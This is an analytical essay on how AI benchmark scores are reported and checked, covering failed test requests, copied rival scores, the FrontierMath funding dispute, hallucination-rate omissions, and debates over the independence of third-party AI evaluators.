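A tester who reaches a model over the internet also depends on the company's servers. Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on Tier 4 in July 2025 while xAI's service was having trouble, and requests for eight of the 48 problems failed. Epoch AI was short of time and counted these problems as wrong. Grok 4 solved one problem and scored 2%. At the same success rate, the eight failed problems would have added nothing to its score, but solving all eight would have raised it to 19%.

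The effect was smaller for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 38% on the 290 problems of the first three tiers. Ten requests failed after repeated tries, and without those failures its score would have been about 39%. Epoch AI published the number of failures, which few launch tables include, so readers can make this correction themselves.

Many companies offer the same open-weight model on their own computers, which adds another complication. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through the American service Fireworks to keep its test problems secure, after checking on public benchmarks that the model did as well there as on DeepSeek's own service. But so many requests failed that Epoch AI used only 100 randomly chosen problems, which made the result less precise.

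The computer used for a test can affect the scores of agents that write and run software. Terminal-Bench gives a model tasks to complete by typing commands into a computer. For version 2.1, its developers repaired 28 of the 89 tasks, some of which had provided too few computing resources. A model could have failed such a task on a small machine and passed it on a larger one with the same commands.

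### How common the problem is

In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, chosen at random from 64 linked by the software library Hugging Face. Only eight of the 40 developers had rerun the rival models under one setup, and 22 had copied some or all of their rivals' scores from other reports. Eight reports included third-party evaluation.

Two AI models read the reports, and a third settled their disagreements. The two readers agreed fairly well on the questions about rival scores. A program checked that every quotation the models gave appeared in the report, but no person has yet checked their classifications. The sample leaves out models with no linked paper, which are the least documented, so copying could be more common among open-weight models as a whole. The findings don't cover closed models such as GPT and Claude.

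Copied scores matter more because different testers often get different results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a score. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

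That does not mean half of all published scores are wrong, because disagreements may be most common for the popular and disputed benchmarks that several organizations run, and different effort settings can change a score by more than 5% without anyone making a mistake. The larger problem is that readers usually cannot find the cause of a disagreement. For 96.5% of the results, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt or the limit on the answer's length. Where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, the developers had published none of these settings and the outside testers had published 16.6% of them.

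Some disagreements are small. Chang and colleagues report that three companies tested Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B on AIME 2025 and got 92.9%, 90.4% and 89.5%. The highest and lowest scores differ by 3.4 points, or about one problem out of 30. Another model's 2-point lead over Qwen3.5-122B might therefore come only from a test setup that produces higher scores.

### When a difference is fair

Giving every model the same setup can still favor some models over others. RedSage-Bench cut off every model's output at the first line break. This did not hurt models that answered immediately, but Qwen3.6 starts a new line while it is still reasoning, so it was cut off before it could answer. When Berriche and colleagues let it finish, its score rose by 85.9 points.

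A company therefore has a legitimate reason to test its model in the setup that suits it best, if customers can use the same setup. Someone choosing a product may care more about ARC Prize's results with the provider adapter than those with the standard harness. A comparison is misleading when one row mixes results from both kinds of setup, as OpenAI's did for Astra and Sol.

The December 2024 score for o3 was misleading in a different way, because customers could not buy the model tested and the released one had the same name. OpenAI may well have measured 25.2% correctly, and Chen mentioned that the test used a lot of computation. A label such as "o3-preview", which ARC Prize later used, would have prevented much of the confusion.

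Retesting every rival model is the better practice, though it is expensive and developers cannot always do it. Türkoğlu recommends retesting where possible and marking the scores that come from elsewhere. The French company Mistral retested all the models in its comparison for its report on Mistral 7B. But a developer can retest a rival carelessly and report a misleadingly low score, so readers also need to know the test settings.

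Chang and colleagues ran four of the ten models in their main table themselves and copied the scores of the other six. They separated the two groups and listed the source of every copied number. They left out any score reported without the benchmark version, even by the model's developer, and used the benchmark owner's leaderboard when sources disagreed. The leaderboard rule led them to use the lower figure for GPT-OSS-120B on Multi-challenge, 45.34, which made the lead of their own model, Rufus-Air, look larger. Rufus-Air scored 65.8, so it would have been ahead with either figure, and readers can check this from the listed sources.

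## Whether independent evaluators change how claims are received

Chang and colleagues listed a source for every score they copied, so readers can check their table, but few will. Most rely on outside evaluators, who have corrected misleading claims, confirmed accurate ones and published results that companies left out. There is much less evidence about how far audiences changed their minds afterwards, and most published scores never get an outside check.

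### How long a correction takes

According to Crouse, Epoch AI published its retest of o3 on 18 April 2025 and found a score of about 10% on FrontierMath, against OpenAI's 25%. This was 119 days after OpenAI's announcement, but testing explains very little of the delay, because customers could not use the model until OpenAI released it on 16 April.

The delay therefore hurt some people more than others. A customer choosing a model in April got the lower figure almost in time, but an investor or official who had drawn conclusions about the pace of AI in December had gone four months without it and had less reason to look for it. Crouse noted that newer OpenAI models had already overtaken o3 by then. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra, so a correction that took as long as o3's would have come after the newer model's release.

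An evaluator that gets a model before its launch can publish results much sooner. ARC Prize published Astra's scores from both harnesses on launch day. The Next Web still had to correct its coverage in a follow-up, so reporters may not use a correction even when it is available immediately.

At the opposite extreme, Martínez's paper on GPT-4's bar exam result appeared in a journal more than a year after the model's launch, and many lawyers who heard the original claim may never have seen the paper.

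These cases suggest that how quickly a claim is corrected depends mostly on when the evaluator gets access, which the company controls until launch day.

### What a confirmation adds

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for their hacking ability, and on 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported test results that it said supported the rating for both models. The institute had tried them on its hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, it reported that both models took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

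The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but weaker evidence of what a customer could do with the versions on sale.

A "Critical" rating both warns officials and impresses buyers, so independent confirmation could make officials more cautious and buyers more eager. Companies see outside support as useful. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the leading developers' industry body, wrote that in appropriate contexts, third-party assessments may help "confirm or build confidence in safety claims."

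A confirmation should add less confidence the more often the evaluator confirms false claims. Suppose 80 of every 100 launch claims are accurate, and an evaluator confirms 95% of the accurate claims and, by mistake, 10% of the inaccurate ones. It confirms 76 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones, so about 97% of confirmed claims are accurate. Now suppose the evaluator is close to the company and confirms 60% of the inaccurate claims. It then confirms 76 accurate claims and 12 inaccurate ones, so about 86% of confirmed claims are accurate, not much higher than the 80% accuracy of all launch claims.

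Readers rarely know these error rates, so they have to judge an evaluator by its reputation and ties. Dave and colleagues say the effect of evaluators' independence on the market is hard to study because researchers cannot observe the same market with and without it. In their simulation, consumers differ in how much they trust published scores over their own experience. The team based this on interviews with practitioners but chose the levels of trust itself, so the simulation can't show whether people trust scores more when they come from a respected evaluator.

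A survey experiment could isolate the effect of naming an outside evaluator. A researcher would show everyone the same launch table, tell half of them that the company measured the scores and the other half that an outside evaluator did, and ask which model they would try first. If naming the evaluator raised the share choosing the top model from 50% to 60%, about 390 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The participants would have to be people who choose models in practice, which would make the study harder to run than its size suggests.

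### Results that launch tables leave out

A benchmark that counts only correct answers treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" alike. Artificial Analysis separates them in its AA-Omniscience test. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model guesses instead of admitting it doesn't know, counting only the questions it fails to answer correctly. In late October 2026, the rate was 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

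Suppose two models each answer 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. The first guesses on 59% of the rest, so it gives 295 wrong answers and admits ignorance 205 times. The second guesses on 4% and gives 20 wrong answers. Both score 50% on an ordinary benchmark, but 37% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 4% of the second's. That difference would matter a great deal to someone looking up a drug dose or a court ruling.

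The 4.2% hallucination rate in OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra and the 59% figure describe different models and measure different things, so they do not contradict each other. A reader who saw only the launch post could easily have concluded that guessing was a minor problem.

The guessing rates probably had less effect on the model's reputation than its rank did. When Artificial Analysis published the 59%, its headline was that OpenAI had the second-best model on the index. The index also gives the rate little weight. According to Artificial Analysis, AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of version 5, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for not hallucinating. If the firm enters 100 minus the hallucination rate, the difference between 59% and 4% is worth about 2.75 points. That is more than the one-point gap between the top two models in October, but a model can offset it with higher scores elsewhere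 in the index. Claude Opus 5.5 led the combined AA-Omniscience score that month while guessing on half of the questions it failed.

Omissions like this are in one way easier to fix than false claims, because the evaluator doesn't have to contradict anyone. When CAISI ran the hard tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, reporters and officials could choose between two estimates of the gap, and CAISI had no control over which one they picked.

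### The FrontierMath funding dispute

A well-known dispute about an evaluator's independence began with the o3 score that Epoch AI later retested. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of new, unpublished problems that OpenAI had paid for. More than 60 mathematicians had written the problems, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use them, The Decoder reported.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI had the problems and their solutions, except for a planned set of 50 for which it would get only the questions. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the result, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

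Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to name its sponsor. It asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement on 20 December. That day, in the fifth version of its paper, it added a sentence thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". The sentence did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or had the answers.

The arrangement became a public controversy in January 2025, after someone complained in a post on the forum LessWrong that contributors had not known about it. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch AI's associate director, apologized and said the organization should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. By Epoch AI's own account, the agreement barred it from naming OpenAI but not from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and it had not told them systematically.

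Meyer (2025) asked OpenAI whether it had used its access to FrontierMath when training o3, but had received no answer when *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* was published. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, told Fortune that OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to make itself seem closer to AGI than it was. He wanted the company to disclose its business arrangements and whether it had trained on the problems, directly or indirectly. Nat McAleese of OpenAI later wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 at all.

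Epoch AI had two safeguards, both weak at the time. One was a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Even without training on them, a company that has the answers can test many versions of a model on a benchmark and keep the one that does best. The other safeguard was the set of 50 problems with hidden solutions. Besiroglu said it already allowed independent checks, but Epoch AI was still finalizing it in January. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI's report was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on those problems.

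Fifty problems would be enough to expose gross cheating. A model that could really solve only 10% of such problems would have roughly a 3 in 1,000 chance of solving 12 or more of the 50, about what a 25% score requires. A set this small could not reliably distinguish a true rate of 25% from one of 20%.

The released o3's low score in the April retest is good, though indirect, evidence that it had not memorized the answers. OpenAI had the solutions to most of Epoch AI's 290 problems, so a model trained on them should have done very well. The score is weaker evidence about the December version, which outsiders could not test on FrontierMath.

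The concealment was a serious mistake even if the score was honest. Readers in December thought OpenAI had been tested on problems it had never seen, and mathematicians had contributed to a company's project without knowing it. OpenAI, unlike its rivals, could also try its models on the problems whenever it liked. Anthropic had still overtaken it by June 2026.

The dispute does not seem to have damaged FrontierMath's standing for long. OpenAI was still advertising FrontierMath scores in 2026, though critics such as Branford and Kraft still bring up the affair. Epoch AI may have recovered its reputation partly because it published an unwelcome result about its sponsor's model three months later.

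### Companies that help to build the tests

Companies with an interest in the results still help to build benchmarks, though some now do so openly. FrontierCode 2.0, which counts for 15% of the Artificial Analysis index, comes from Cognition, which sells coding agents. The index also ranks models from OpenAI, which competes with Cognition through its own coding agent, Codex.

Artificial Analysis runs the test three times per task in its own harness, so Cognition cannot adjust the scores. But Cognition chose the 132 tasks and the standard for passing them. The tasks are private, so outsiders can't check whether they suit one company's models.

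Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on FrontierCode and GPT-6 Astra scored 42%, a difference of about five tasks. FrontierCode has a weight of 15%, so that difference adds 0.6 points to Opus's lead on the index, where it beat Astra 58 to 57. Without FrontierCode, the published scores imply that Opus would lead by about 0.4 points, but they are rounded, so Astra could have been ahead. Nothing suggests that Cognition, which supplied FrontierCode, favored Anthropic. But a supplier's choice of tasks can plausibly decide which model takes first place, the result that headlines report.

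In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate index of how well models find and repair security flaws. Collinear AI and Vercel each supplied one of its three tests, and IBM and Nvidia advised on its scope and methodology. Nvidia publishes open-weight models, so it advised on a kind of test its own models could take. The launch page lists what each of the four companies contributed, which is much better disclosure than Epoch AI gave about OpenAI in 2024. Disclosure lets readers discount a result, but few people who see a ranking in a news story will see the list of partners.

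Evaluators accept this kind of help because good tests are expensive and specialists often work for companies. Epoch AI gave the same reason for accepting help with FrontierMath. It had approached several potential funders before reaching its agreement with OpenAI.

### Donations from AI companies' employees

An evaluator can refuse fees from AI companies and still depend on money from the industry. Transluce is a non-profit evaluator. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. This money was all donated without conditions, and none came from the companies themselves. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, though it allows itself to if it discloses them.

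Transluce also bars people from evaluating a developer's models if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including through a spouse or dependent. Transluce itself holds no shares in AI developers. It counts donors as a developer's employees only if they worked there when they gave the money, so the 32% would exclude any donor who had left Anthropic but kept valuable shares. The share of revenue from people with a stake in Anthropic could therefore be higher.

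Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has been mapping the field's funding, thinks the problem goes well beyond individual donors. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that Transluce founded and chairs. He argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR and was a founding adviser at Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about the same structure if the companies sold oil or tobacco.

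Bak-Coleman borrows his test of independence from METR's own policy. The test is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is sensible, and because the test depends on perception, an honest evaluator can fail it. But Bak-Coleman's map shows connections without showing that they distorted results, and some evaluators have published findings that must have displeased their funders. Epoch AI's retest of o3 is the clearest example. Such examples don't settle the matter either, because outsiders cannot see findings that an evaluator softened or never published.

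### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

By September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies had called for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access to its systems and staff. The Forum responded on 18 September with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It set five conditions:

- Evaluators should keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. AI companies should not own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings.
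- Companies should embed several organizations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may remove sensitive details, but only within a limited time.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and funding should continue if the findings are unflattering.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a company's own highly privileged employees.

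More than 100 people signed the letter, all in a personal capacity, including the chief executives of Artificial Analysis and Vals AI. It concerns safety assessments inside companies, while benchmark firms mostly test models from outside. Adopting its first condition would be awkward for a benchmark firm that also sells services to the companies whose models it ranks. The right to publish would have prevented the worst of the FrontierMath affair.

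The Forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, dates from December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. It includes a checklist for evaluators to complete, and METR and Transluce were among the first to use it. After Bak-Coleman's first article, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026) replied in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the 19-page standard has gaps that ordinary conflict-of-interest rules closed long ago.

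One gap in the checklist is that it covers only evaluators who work for the company or a direct competitor during the evaluation, not those whose job there ended last month or who have an offer still open. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman found that Tom Cunningham had left OpenAI for METR and worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and that the report's checklist does not mention his earlier job. When METR assessed Anthropic before it went public, one evaluator was in talks about working there, and METR correctly answered "No" to the question about current employment.

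For the second case, Bak-Coleman links to the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist did not require it. That counts in METR's favor and against the checklist, since a less careful evaluator could have given the same checklist answer without mentioning the talks.

A second gap is that AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor to control the evaluator, though it forbids the company under evaluation to do so. In November 2026, OpenAI named Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models, as an embedded assessor. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire the year before. If Anthropic still holds the shares, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose them but would not prohibit the arrangement because of them. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

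Some of this criticism is a little harsh, because AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation, which should reasonably cover a pending job offer. A specific question is still better than a general one, because people who have a conflict are often slow to notice it. The Forum could easily add "or in the past four years" to the employment question. It called its conditions incomplete and wrote that "far more work will be necessary".

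### Access as a source of pressure

Bak-Coleman's hardest objection is that no disclosure form can remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may lose its early access, and nobody can prove why. This applies to benchmark testers as much as to safety assessors. Early access lets ARC Prize publish on launch day instead of months later, so a company that withdrew it could slow down corrections without breaking any agreement.

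Written terms can limit this pressure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends an agreement covering the evaluator's access, the handling of confidential information, conflicts of interest and legal protection. The agreement might include non-disclosure terms and rules about who keeps the evaluator's notes. If the developer has too much control over these terms, people may stop believing the assessment, even if it is sound. Rotating evaluators reduces the risk that they grow too close to the company, but each new one has to learn its systems from the beginning.

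*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) goes further and treats independence as a feature of the arrangements rather than of the evaluator. It depends on who controls the computers, data, funding and access to models, and on whether the evaluator can publish, repeat and continue the work. Kenya got access by taking part in a joint exercise in testing AI agents, but the public record does not show how long that access would last or whether Kenya could renew it. An evaluator in that position may be honest and still be unable to check a company's next claim.

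Access also has to produce something that other people can use, which is the concern of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). Canada's government proposes in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators publish as much as possible, including enough for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and, where feasible, for others to repeat it. Keeping test questions private is in tension with this proposal, because outsiders can't check them for mistakes. The errors that Epoch AI corrected in FrontierMath in June 2026 had been there for more than a year. A benchmark maker could reduce the tension by publishing its full harness and settings from the start, and old questions when it replaces them.

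### Separating payment from choice

Many of these problems arise because the company that makes the claim also chooses the evaluator, pays for the work or grants the access. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that claims about AI safety rest entirely on companies' own tests or on outside assessors they selected. "Entirely" is too strong, since the UK institute and CAISI are government bodies. The proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) likewise treats separating who pays from who evaluates as the first step towards financial independence.

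A company that can choose its evaluator has a reason to prefer a lenient one, which is more likely to approve its claims. A clearinghouse that assigned evaluators at random would remove that choice, but it would do little to shorten delays like the one over o3 unless a law or contract also required companies to give evaluators access to models before release.

California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits before these questions are settled, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the EU's AI Office held on how qualified and independent outside evaluators must be. Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with evaluators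 despite doubts about the science and the field's independence, according to Huo's NPR report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. An audit that is easy to pass would be worse than none if it led readers to stop asking who had run the test.
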